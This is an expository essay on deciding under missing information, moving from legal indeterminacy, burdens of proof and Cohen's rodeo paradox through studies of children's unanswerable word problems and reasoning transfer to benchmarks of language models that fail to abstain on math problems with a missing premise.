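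The best support for this comes from pairs of rules that point in opposite directions. Solum recounts one from Duncan Kennedy, a leading member of the movement, in which a builder agrees to do a job for $10,000, then demands $12,000 for the same work, and the customer gives in. Under one rule, the customer does not have to pay the extra $2,000, because the builder gave nothing in return. Under another, a judge may find that they cancelled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price. Kennedy argued that the two rules cover almost the same situations, so neither explains why a judge chose it over the other.

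Solum replies with easy cases. The first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and a homeowner who eats ice cream in private breaks no law. A sceptic could add facts, such as that the ice cream was stolen, but the need to add them shows that the original case had an answer.

Solum then separates two claims that the critics had run together, that the law is indeterminate and that it is underdetermined (his word is "underdeterminate"). The law is determinate in a case if only one of the orders a judge could imaginably make is consistent with it, indeterminate if all of them are, and underdetermined if several are but others aren't. One critic, Girardeau Spann, had argued that even the minimum age of 35 for an American president is open to interpretation, because its purpose may have been to ensure maturity, and a precocious 34-year-old might be mature enough. Solum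 points out that this reading would still exclude a very immature eleven-year-old, so Spann had shown at most that the rule was underdetermined.

Some sceptics argue more generally that no form of words can fix how people must apply it. Someone could insist that a blue Mercedes is not a "motor vehicle" on Tuesdays, and any definition we gave in reply would need interpreting too. Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, offers two theorems in this spirit, one that examples can't determine a legal rule and another that words can't. On this view, neither precedents nor statutes limit which outcomes are legally correct. Solum accepts that words alone guarantee nothing but thinks this has no practical importance, because drivers share a way of reading traffic rules and stop at red lights anyway. Pi also accepts that legal decisions may show regular patterns, but attributes them to causes outside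 the law, such as social conditioning. A driver who wants to avoid a fine can rely on the patterns whichever explanation is right.

Solum refutes the claim that the law allows any outcome at all, noting that even in the hardest case the judgment will go to one of the parties and not to a passing stranger. But the law may still allow either party to win. How often that happens is partly an empirical question, which he leaves open, and published judgments are a poor guide to the answer because litigated disputes are unusual. Schauer quotes an earlier scholar, Karl Llewellyn, who said that they are to disputes in general what "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life. People seldom pay lawyers to fight over a clear rule, and the Supreme Court picks many of its cases because the law is unclear.

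Rasulov, in *What CLS Meant by the Indeterminacy Thesis*, draws a subtler claim from the movement's writings, that lawyers produce legal uncertainty. A provision that seems clear to a layperson may seem ambiguous to a professional, and a lawyer with a cause may find a reading that a neutral scholar missed. On this account, how settled a rule seems depends on who has fought over it, how hard and for how long. An ingenious reading may still fail in court, so finding one does not prove that the law was unsettled. But the account does identify a difference from arithmetic, since lawyers can come to see a gap in a rule because one of them had a reason to look for it, whereas the payphone problem lacks its opening rate however many people examine it.

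Uncertainty in the law mattered to the critics because they thought it undermined the authority of courts. Ken Kress answered them in a 1989 essay, reprinted in shortened form in *Legal Hermeneutics* (Leyh 1992). As Kress reconstructs their argument, citizens consent to the legislature's rules, and judges have authority only when they apply those rules. If the law is too uncertain to apply, judges are making it up and citizens have no duty to obey. Kress rejects the first premise because almost nobody has consented to the state. He then considers other possible reasons for obeying the law. For instance, people who owe obedience because they accept the benefits of a fair system may owe it in unclear cases too. He concludes that moderate uncertainty rarely affects the duty to obey, but he doesn't consider radical uncertainty. His argument concerns what people should do once a court has ruled,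 so it doesn't help those who have to act before then.

### How courts decide without knowing

In the case of the car that may have crossed the grass at night, a judge can't leave the fine undecided, because doing nothing would let the driver keep the money, just as if the driver had won. Courts therefore have rules for deciding cases when there isn't enough evidence. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence isn't good enough, and the standard of proof determines how good it has to be. In most civil cases, the person who brings the claim must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Americans call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and lawyers in many Commonwealth countries call it the balance of probabilities. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

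The formula for a treatment threshold also gives a standard of proof. The threshold is F / (F + M), where F is the harm of wrongly holding someone liable and M is the harm of wrongly letting someone off. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, so the formula helps explain the standard, but judges do not apply it as a rule.

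The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. Suppose the driver admits crossing the grass but says that a warden, who has since died, gave her permission. Nobody else was there, and her story is as likely to be true as false. She pays the fine if she has to prove that she had permission, but not if the park has to prove that she didn't. The evidence is the same either way, and the court can't tell from it what the warden said. The court can still reach a decision because it only has to determine whether the side with the burden of proof has proved its case.

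So a judgment for the driver means that the other side failed to prove its case, not that the court found that she told the truth. Someone who reads it as a finding of truth is assuming a fact that nobody proved, like someone who invents an opening rate for the payphone.

Courts use burdens of proof when facts are missing, and they have similar tie-breakers for unclear wording. American courts may read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it is still ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it, and courts in many countries read an unclear contract term against the party who drafted it. Judges can still disagree about whether the wording is unclear enough to need a tie-breaker.

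### Looking further, or giving no answer

In the English and American tradition, judges mostly rely on the evidence that the parties bring, but an agency can often gather more. For example, a benefits office can write to an employer, and a safety inspector can visit the factory. Agencies can sometimes fill gaps in the law as well. Hart describes legislatures that require industries to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and leave an administrative body to decide what that means for each industry. The body may first hold something like a judicial inquiry into the facts, and the legislature may postpone penalties until the body has made its rules. Because of this deferral, firms don't have to wait until after an accident to learn which precautions they should have taken.

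In theory, a court can instead declare that the law does not settle the case. Lawyers call this a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". In the Roman Republic, the phrase expressed doubt about whether the accused was guilty, a gap in the facts. Modern lawyers mostly use it for gaps in the law, and national courts very rarely make such a finding. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted.

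The best-known modern example is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion to the United Nations General Assembly on the legality of nuclear weapons. The court said it could not conclude definitively whether using them would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. It could leave the question open more easily than a court deciding a dispute between two parties, because it was giving advice and no claimant was waiting for a remedy.

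### A thousand spectators and 499 payments

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised a case to show that courts must do more than compare the harms of possible errors, because evidence can take the probability past the threshold and still not justify a verdict. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid for admission. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue A for the price of admission. The probability that A didn't pay is 501/1,000, or 50.1%, just over the civil standard. Cohen thought it plainly unjust that A should lose. According to *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021), almost all of the hundreds of philosophical and legal articles on statistical proof have since focused on this case.

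Cohen added that if the organisers can win against A, they can win against everyone else in the seats. If admission cost $10, the organisers should have received $10,000 in all, but they took only $4,990 at the gate. The table compares three policies that a court could apply to all 1,000 spectators.

| Each spectator now pays | Organisers' total receipts | Resulting errors |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $14,990 | 499 people pay twice and lose $4,990 between them |
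| Nothing | $4,990 | 501 people pay nothing and the organisers lose $5,010 |
| $5.01 | $10,000 | 499 people overpay by $5.01 each and 501 underpay by $4.99 each |

Holding everyone liable leaves slightly less money with the wrong people than holding nobody liable. People who think A should win therefore can't argue that this result reduces error. The third policy gives the organisers exactly what they should have received, but it charges every spectator the wrong amount.

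Cohen blamed the ordinary mathematics of probability. The probabilities that A paid and that A didn't pay must add up to 1, so if A's side has 49.9%, the organisers get 50.1%, even though neither side has produced any evidence about A himself. He proposed that courts instead compare how strong a case each side has built, which allows both cases to be weak. He found support in *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co.* (1940), where the judge said that a majority of the current year's cars being coloured rather than black would not prove that an undescribed car was coloured, and that the evidence had to produce "actual belief" in the claim.

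Belief can't be the whole explanation, because a strong enough statistic can produce belief too. If only one of the 1,000 spectators had paid, many people would believe that A hadn't, but some would still hesitate to hold A liable. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) treats the problem as one of fairness, especially when the statistics don't provide a coherent account of what the defendant did.

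### How much evidence stands behind a probability?

A different explanation starts from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which distinguishes a claim's probability from the weight of the evidence, roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind that probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

In a variant of Cohen's rodeo, the court has also heard from A's friends, studied A's bank records and questioned the staff at the gate. Their evidence conflicts and cancels out, so the probability that A didn't pay is still 50.1%, but it now carries more weight because it rests on a great deal of evidence about A. Weight matters because missing evidence might have changed the probability. Suppose someone who watched the gate can tell payers from non-payers 80% of the time. If this witness says that A paid, the probability that A didn't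 falls from 50.1% to about 20%. If the witness says that A didn't pay, it rises to about 80%. A court that decides from the head count alone gives up the chance to be right much more often.

Dale Nance, an American scholar of evidence law, made the weight of evidence central to *The Burdens of Proof* (2016). He argues that a court should first consider whether the parties have supplied the evidence it is reasonable to expect, and only then whether the claim is probable enough. A doctor faces a similar decision about whether to order another test before treating. Nance's approach also gives a good reason to rule against organisers who could easily have issued tickets.

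Defenders of ordinary probability have several replies. One is that the probability was never really 50.1%. When organisers sue someone without offering any evidence about that person, a court may suspect that better evidence would have hurt their case, and lower its estimate. This is sensible in real lawsuits, where there is usually more evidence to find, but Cohen designed his example to rule it out. In a later version, the management picks a person at random from the seats and the court has no other facts, so neither the choice of defendant nor the lack of witnesses is evidence about A.

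They also point out that courts rely on uncertain evidence all the time. If 300 of the 1,000 spectators had paid, the head count would give a 70% chance that A hadn't. A court might well accept an eyewitness whose evidence left the same 30% risk of error, so the risk alone can't explain why the head count is unacceptable. The obvious difference is that the eyewitness saw A, and A's lawyer can ask about the light, the distance and the crowd, while the head count gives A nothing to challenge. Whether this difference makes the verdict more accurate or only fairer to A is still disputed.

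A third reply is to accept the result. If there is nothing more to learn, refusing to rule against A only changes who suffers from a mistake. This reply is hard to rebut with a theory of weight like Nance's. If the reason for demanding more evidence is that someone could get it, the demand lapses when nobody can, and the organisers win at 50.1%. Anyone who still thinks A should win needs another reason, such as fairness. Weight seems to explain why bare statistics are usually insufficient in real courts, but it doesn't fully explain most people's reaction to the rodeo case.

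### Who can decline to answer

A judge usually has to decide who wins, even when declining to say what happened. In the night-time case, the judge can say that the park hasn't proved its claim, and some courts can adjourn for more evidence or dismiss a claim but let the claimant bring it again. With the toy car, the judge normally has to choose an interpretation of the rule, though the ruling can be narrow enough to settle the case without deciding whether the rule covers bicycles.

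An adviser has more freedom. A lawyer can tell the driver, "I can't say whether your car was there, but on this evidence the park will probably lose." Knowing who bears the burden of proof lets the lawyer predict the likely outcome without enough information to say whether the car was there. In the toy car case, the lawyer can explain both readings and say which one a court is more likely to adopt. Presenting either reading as settled would be premature, but saying "it depends" would be a needless abstention when the child is six and the exemption covers her.

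A claims officer can often defer a decision. If an application for unemployment benefit doesn't say why the applicant left the job, the officer can ask the applicant and the former employer before paying or refusing the claim. But the applicant may have no income while the officer waits for replies. If the replies never come, the officer has to apply the burden of proof and decide without knowing why the applicant left, as a judge would. Researchers have also used cases of this kind to test language models.

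## Whether people carry this skill from one subject to another

Doctors, judges and claims officers have to notice that a fact is missing before they can ask for it or decide without it. Children could practise this at school, but nearly all their word problems have answers. Several experiments show what children do when a problem has no answer. Others test whether adults who learn to reason better in one subject also reason better in another.

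### The captain's age

Around 1980, the elementary-school team at a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble asked 97 French pupils, aged about seven to nine: "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) reports that 76 of them worked out an age from the numbers of animals. When the team tried similar problems on more classes, 127 of 171 pupils in the younger classes took them seriously, compared with 23 of 118 in the older classes.

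The pupils gave some thought to how they combined the numbers. One of them, asked to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, rejected adding and subtracting because 130 and 120 seemed too big for an age. The pupil then divided and got 25, which seemed all right. The pupil had checked whether the answer was believable, but not whether the question could be answered. This kind of check can make the mistake harder to spot, because it removes only the absurd answers.

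Pupils who noticed that one problem lacked information didn't reliably notice it in the next, either. In a class of 28, nine pupils said they couldn't work out the age of a captain whose sheep had fallen overboard. The same nine then read about a classroom with 7 rows of 4 tables and gave an answer when asked the teacher's age. One boy, Peter, had called the first problem silly because it talked about sheep and then asked about a captain. He found the second less silly and answered 28. He seems to have objected to the change of subject rather than the missing information.

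Wu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a school in Nanchong, China, later set the original problem for its fifth-graders, and that local officials defended it as a test of critical thinking. One pupil answered 36. Another said the captain must be at least 18, because minors cannot legally operate a vessel. The second pupil used outside knowledge to set a lower limit without inventing an exact age, much as the payphone caller can tell that $7 is not enough.

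### Bad reasoning, or obedience to the rules of school?

Lieven Verschaffel, Brian Greer and Erik De Corte tested children on problems that have sensible replies, though not the kind that teachers usually expect. For example, if Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8 kilometres from it, how far apart do they live? The answer could be anything from 9 kilometres, if they live in the same direction from the school, to 25, if they live in opposite directions. In *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, they report that Flemish ten- and eleven-year-olds took such real-world considerations into account in only 17% of their responses to ten problems, including routine answers accompanied by a sensible comment.

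Warnings made little difference. *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010) describes a Japanese experiment in which pupils who were warned responded realistically 20% of the time, compared with 15% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In China, 21% of responses were realistic when the test sheet warned that some problems were harder than they looked, and 28% when it instead asked pupils to think about the real situation and whether simple arithmetic suited it.

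A realistic task helped much more. In an experiment by DeFranco and Curcio, 20 children had to say how many 40-seat buses 328 people would need. Dividing 328 by 40 gives 8.2, so they would need nine buses, but only two children gave a realistic answer. When the same children had to telephone for minivans to take a class to a party, 16 ordered a suitable number. However, both versions supplied every necessary fact, and the difficulty was in rounding up. The experiment shows that a practical task can help children use common sense, but not that it helps them notice a missing fact.

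De Corte and colleagues think children who give absurd answers are following the unwritten rules of school. According to these rules, every problem has one answer, contains everything needed to find it, and probably requires all the numbers given. Following them usually earns good marks. When 332 student teachers marked answers to problems like the one about Bruce and Alice, they accepted 56% of the unrealistic answers as correct, but only 47% of the realistic ones. One 13-year-old told an interviewer that she knew the relevant facts about the world but would never think to use them, because "Math isn't about things like that."

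De Corte and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence for these rules. Obedience also can't easily explain why warnings had so little effect, since a child who sees the gap and keeps quiet should speak up once an adult says they may. Perhaps children who have followed the rules for years stop looking for gaps. This fits a German study in which the share of children who tried to solve nonsense problems rose between kindergarten and fourth grade. In Grenoble, however, older pupils did better than younger ones. Answer-only training sets similar rules for language models.

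Longer teaching may succeed where warnings fail. In *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School*, Verschaffel and De Corte tried to teach a class of fifth-graders to treat word problems as descriptions of real situations. The pupils worked in groups and discussed what counts as a good problem and a good answer. De Corte and colleagues report encouraging results compared with two ordinary classes, on a test that included unfamiliar kinds of problem. But only one class was taught this way, and all the problems were still in arithmetic.

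### A short lesson about small samples

Some rules about evidence apply to almost any subject. One is the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is usually a better guide than a small one. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught this rule and tested whether people used it elsewhere. In one of their problems, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides, on too little evidence, that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better.

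The first experiment had 347 participants, both adults and high-school students. Without training, they used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers. A one-sentence definition of the rule made almost no difference (44%). A fuller explanation with a demonstration raised the figure to 56%, worked examples alone to 54%, and both together to 64%. Among the answers that used statistics, the share that used statistics well rose from 54% to 71% with the full training, which took about 25 minutes.

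Fong and colleagues also checked whether training had only made people more likely to complain that a sample was too small. This matters because doubting a good sample is like declining to answer a question that can be answered. The complaint was wrong on seven of the problems, and training made little difference on four of them. On the other three, the error rate was about 16% in the trained groups and 10% in the untrained ones. Training therefore made people a little too suspicious, but it seems mostly to have improved their judgment.

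The worked examples were about measurable things, such as sports results, but the participants improved just as much on problems about lotteries and personal matters, such as choosing a college. In a second experiment, with 166 students, examples from one subject again gave no special advantage on problems about that subject. These results look like strong evidence of transfer, but the participants took the test straight after the lesson. They were also told in the instructions that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a hint that a doctor reading a patient's file does not get.

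In another experiment, researchers removed the hint by pretending to run a survey about sport. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, some in the first week and others in the last, and asked why baseball's best new player usually does worse the following year. A good answer is that an exceptional first season probably involved some luck. At the start of the course, 16% gave a statistical answer, and at the end 37% did. The course also helped with a question about batting averages but made no difference on two others, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. They didn't survey students outside the course, so some of the gain may have come from something other than the course.

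Training may also improve how people explain their decisions more than how they make them. In *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, Neilens (2005) found that lessons on the same rule improved reasoning about everyday problems but eliminated bias only in written justifications.

### Two years of graduate school

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) compared students of medicine, law, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan. It tested them at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third.

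Some questions were about statistics and research methods, often in everyday settings. In one, a mayor credits the police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and students have to see that an 18% fall in similar cities nearby would undermine this claim.

Others tested conditional reasoning, which is reasoning about "if" statements. In one problem, an airport official has to check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera vaccination. Each form shows the passenger's status on one side and vaccinations on the other. The official can see one side of four forms, marked "transit", "entering", "cholera, hepatitis" and "typhoid". The official needs to turn over only "entering" and "typhoid", since nothing on the back of the other two could reveal a passenger entering without the vaccination. This is close to recognising insufficient information, because the official has to work out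 which missing facts could change the decision.

The table shows how much students improved. Each figure is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of individual gains, calculated from the published significance tests.

| Field | Students retested | Statistics and methods | Conditional reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
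| Chemistry | 18 | No significant change | No significant change |

Lehman and colleagues explain the pattern by what each field teaches. Psychology and medicine deal constantly with chance and uncertain causes, and law students get a lot of practice with permissions and obligations. Chemistry students mostly study causes that reliably produce their effects. General training in logic may not replace this practice. In an earlier experiment that Nisbett helped run, an entire logic course did not improve conditional reasoning, but a short lesson about obligations did.

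Students chose their own fields, so people drawn to psychology might have improved anyway. But practice with the test is unlikely to explain the gains, because 129 other medical students who took it twice, six weeks apart, did no better the second time on any of these kinds of reasoning. A smaller study at UCLA compared first-year and third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, the average score on statistics and methods was 41% for first-years and 64% for third-years. In chemistry it was 29% and 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

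This is good evidence that professional training can improve reasoning about everyday matters. It is weaker evidence about transfer in the other direction, from arithmetic to professional judgment. If Lehman and colleagues are right about chemistry, word problems with a single correct answer may be poor preparation for fields where the evidence is uncertain.

### Why many psychologists expect little transfer

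Plato thought that arithmetic made even slow pupils quicker at everything else, and European schools long taught Latin for a similar reason. Psychologists call this idea formal discipline. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that provided strong evidence against it. For example, people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved much less at estimating other sizes and shapes. Thorndike argued that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. He later described training the mind as "the development of thousands of particular independent capacities".

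People often fail to use what they know because they don't recognise that it applies. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About 30% of them solved the problem without a hint, and about 75% did once the experimenter suggested using the story.

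Fong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Participants used statistics in 75% of answers to problems that obviously involved chance but only 33% of answers to problems about personal judgments. When they used statistics, they did so about equally well on both kinds of problem.

Recent reviews of broad mental training are mostly discouraging. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined earlier reviews of programmes such as memory exercises, music lessons and chess. Once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, far transfer was close to zero. Ronny Scherer and colleagues (2019) found better results for computer programming, with moderate average gains in other skills, including mathematics and reasoning.

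These findings are compatible with those of Fong and colleagues, because memory exercises are supposed to strengthen a general ability, whereas the lesson on samples taught a specific rule that applies in many situations. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) sets out dimensions for judging how far apart two situations are. The telephone survey was far from the statistics classroom in setting and purpose, but the students could use the same rule in both. Students who learn to spot a deleted number are likely to carry the skill to other subjects if they learn a rule such as "ask whether a missing fact could change the answer", and less likely to if they only learn what incomplete word problems look like.

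### Good on one case, poor on the next

A study of physicians gives a different reason to doubt that the skill transfers. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka described how physicians questioned actors playing patients. The physicians formed possible diagnoses early and then gathered evidence to test them. The physicians their colleagues considered outstanding did not seem to use a different method from the rest. Success on one case was also a poor guide to success on another, which researchers call case specificity.

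One explanation is that doctors need particular knowledge to see what is missing. A tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, can cause chest pain that resembles a heart attack, and it can also make blood pressure differ between the arms. If a record gives blood pressure for only one arm, a doctor who thinks of a tear will notice the missing reading, but one who doesn't may think the record is complete even after checking carefully for gaps.

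But a weak relationship between two cases does not prove that no general skill exists. Later studies typically found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases. If the correlation between any two cases is r, then the correlation between average scores on two sets of k cases is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 10, this comes to 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. So doctors can differ consistently in overall ability even though a single case shows little of it. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2006), in *How Specific Is Case Specificity?*, also found that scores on a medical licensing exam varied more between questions about the same case than between cases. Part of the inconsistency therefore has little to do with the patient's disease. A general skill could explain the consistent differences between doctors, but so could wider medical knowledge.

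In premature closure, a doctor may have the necessary knowledge but fail to connect it with the case, just as people who had read the fortress story often failed to apply it to a new problem.

### Children who learned to say "I have to guess"

Klahr and Chen, in *Overcoming the Positive-Capture Strategy in Young Children* (2003), came closer to testing the skill itself. They showed four- and five-year-olds an object, such as a necklace of red beads, and three closed boxes that each held beads of one colour. The experimenter had made the necklace with beads from only one box. As the boxes were opened one by one, the children had to say whether they knew for sure which box it was or would have to guess.

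The children found it especially hard to say "guess" when they had seen red beads in one box and another box was still closed. "Guess" was the right answer because the closed box might hold red beads too, but before training, fewer than 20% of their answers here were right. They stopped considering alternatives, like doctors who settle on the first diagnosis that fits. In a separate experiment, a story in which the answer would earn another child praise or blame did not make them more careful.

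In two training sessions, the experimenter corrected the children and explained why. Of the 21 who completed the study, 7 of the 10 trained children then used the right rule on new materials, compared with 2 of the 11 untrained. To count as using the rule, a child had to get at least 16 of 20 judgments right, including at least 4 of the 6 hardest.

A child who always said "guess" would have met this standard, because that was the right answer to 17 of the 20 judgments. But Klahr and Chen also scored the children's explanations, and the trained five-year-olds usually gave good ones, so they had probably learned more than just to be cautious. The evidence is weaker for the four-year-olds, whose combined scores for answers and explanations did not improve significantly in one of the hard situations.

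Seven months later, training no longer made a clear difference. Eight of the ten five-year-olds used the rule, but only one of the eleven four-year-olds did. The untrained five-year-olds had caught up, perhaps because they were older or because they had learned from seeing the boxes open. All the tasks were variations on the same puzzle, so the experiment didn't test whether the rule would help with a different kind of problem.

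### What a direct test would need

None of these researchers trained people on unanswerable sums and then tested their clinical or legal judgment. Data-sufficiency questions from the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, would be suitable exercises because they ask whether given facts are enough to answer a question. Researchers could randomly assign some medical and law students to practise these questions and others to practise ordinary sums. Weeks later, without mentioning the training, they could give both groups patient files and legal disputes, some with enough information for a decision and some without. Including both kinds would show whether the students had become better at telling them apart or only more hesitant.

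The evidence on people suggests that the first group would do better on new sums, and that a reminder to look for missing facts would help them with the files and disputes. Without the reminder, the benefit would probably be small.

A language model could do better or worse than these students. It has processed far more medical and legal text than any student could read, so it may more often have the knowledge needed to notice that information is missing. But people often fail to use knowledge they already have, and we can't learn from experiments on people whether training a model on incomplete sums would make it more likely to use its medical knowledge when a test result is missing.

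## Language models on mathematical problems with a missing premise

Language models solve school word problems far more reliably than they notice that one has no solution. The measured gap depends on how researchers build the test, what they tell the model to do, and how developers trained the model.

### Making a problem unanswerable

The obvious way to make a problem with a missing premise is to delete a number from a complete one. Fan and colleagues did this to 582 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems. They chose problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and had people discard any problem that still had an answer. The check matters because some numbers are redundant. If a class has 30 pupils, of whom 12 are girls and 18 are boys, a reader can work out any one of these numbers from the other two.

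In harder problems, the gap may appear only after some work. One competition problem that Fan and colleagues adapted describes a school of 360 students and three subjects: calculus, physics and chemistry. It gives the number of students who take calculus, each pair of subjects, all three and none, and says that twice as many take chemistry as physics. The answer is that 110 take physics. Without the sentence about chemistry, the other figures show only that enrolments in physics and chemistry total 330, so physics could have anywhere from 90 to 195 students. A reader has to do the algebra to discover this, because the wording gives no sign that a premise is missing.

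Tong and colleagues automated the search for a fact that the answer needs. A language model writes out the solution as a diagram, with arrows from each fact to the conclusions that depend on it. It then picks a fact on the path to the answer and deletes it or makes it vague. For example, it might omit the number of points that a contest awards for a right answer, or say that Rekha sits "with" two other girls instead of between them. An automatic check discards problems that still have an answer. Experts labelled 556 candidates and found that 94.4% of those the check had passed as unanswerable were in fact unanswerable. Tong and colleagues relied on this check for their 120,000 training problems, but three experts verified the 274 problems in their test.

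Even expert labels can be debatable. One of the 274 defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, for any positive integer n less than 10, and asks for 11. The approved response objects that the definition doesn't cover 11. Many people would apply it anyway and answer 28, which seems a reasonable guess at what the questioner meant.

### A missing number is harder to spot than a change of subject

Fan and colleagues made another 300 problems by attaching the question from one problem to the text of another. In one of these, the text states how many cookies Paco ate, but the question is how many pencils "she" has. The table shows how often five models abstained on these problems and on problems with a deleted fact. The results date from April 2025, and all five models are from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 are ordinary chat models, and the other three are reasoning models.

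| Model | Mismatched question | Deleted number, primary school | Deleted fact, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

Like Peter, the Grenoble pupil who thought it silly to talk about sheep and then ask about a captain, the models usually flagged questions that changed the subject. They flagged missing numbers much less often. GPT-4o would have looked almost perfect on a test that used only mismatched questions.

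The reasoning models also wrote far more when a number was missing. DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 3,246 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 1,226 for the complete versions of the same problems. GPT-4o's responses averaged about 200 tokens for both. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 worked for several minutes and answered 2.

GPT-4o needlessly abstained on 0.5% of the intact primary-school problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.2%. These rates give GPT-4o a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3, and DeepSeek-R1 about 1.9 for both. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly more reluctant to abstain. It may also have been worse at telling intact problems from those with a missing premise, but this is uncertain because GPT-4o needlessly abstained only about three times and DeepSeek-R1 about once.

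### Doubting the problem and answering it anyway

DeepSeek-R1 rarely abstained, but its responses often expressed doubt. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of the reasoning for a suspicion that the problem was unsolvable. GPT-4o found one in 95.5% of the responses to problems with a deleted number, and on average it first appeared at about the second step.

A model that doubted every problem would score just as well on this measure. But DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing and only 4 times when the problem was intact. Its responses were longer when a number was missing, but they still contained about four times as many of these words per step, so the doubt does seem to be a reaction to the missing number.

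*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* looks more closely at what happens between a model's doubt about a problem and its answer. Its results date from August 2025 and cover five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models were instructed not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of 284 flawed problems.

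The models failed either by inventing the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about buying an appliance, or by reworking the problem until they reached their limit of 10,000 tokens. The weakest model reached the limit on 55% of the problems, invented an answer on 28%, and abstained on 17%. Its low abstention rate therefore came more from running out of tokens than from answering prematurely.

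The researchers then interrupted the model's working at each "wait" and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model would have reached its length limit, it correctly answered "I don't know" at at least one interruption. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often could. This is weaker evidence that the models had noticed the missing information themselves, because the request reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

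Finally, the researchers used a probe, which reads signs of answerability from a model's internal activity, to decide when to interrupt with a reminder. The reminder said that information might be missing, forbade guessing and told the model to stop if it was relying on anything unstated. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 62% to 61%. The strongest model's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 65%. This suggests that much of the failure came from not acting on signs that information was missing, although the reminder also helped the models notice the problem.

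### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions on many subjects. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models each was made from. One reasoning model abstained on 43% of the unanswerable questions, down from 71% for its ordinary counterpart, and the other abstained on 46%, down from 66%. The average fall is 24 percentage points, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 24%. The relative falls are 39% and 30%.

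Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science sets, even though reasoning training had made the models more accurate in those subjects. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's thinking allowance in stages from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed level or got worse. Model size made almost no difference to abstention. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, and the 405-billion-parameter version abstained on 68%.

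Both reasoning models in this comparison had learned largely by imitating worked solutions from other models, so reinforcement learning may not explain their results. Kirichenko and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning in Tülu 3, a model family whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. After reinforcement learning, average abstention fell only from 53% to 51% in the smaller version and from 67% to 66% in the larger one.

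A model can pick up the problem by training on another model's responses. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small ordinary model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined letters. Afterwards it wrote longer responses to primary-school word problems and abstained less often when a number was missing. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas with undefined letters, so most of the 50 examples probably showed it failing to abstain.

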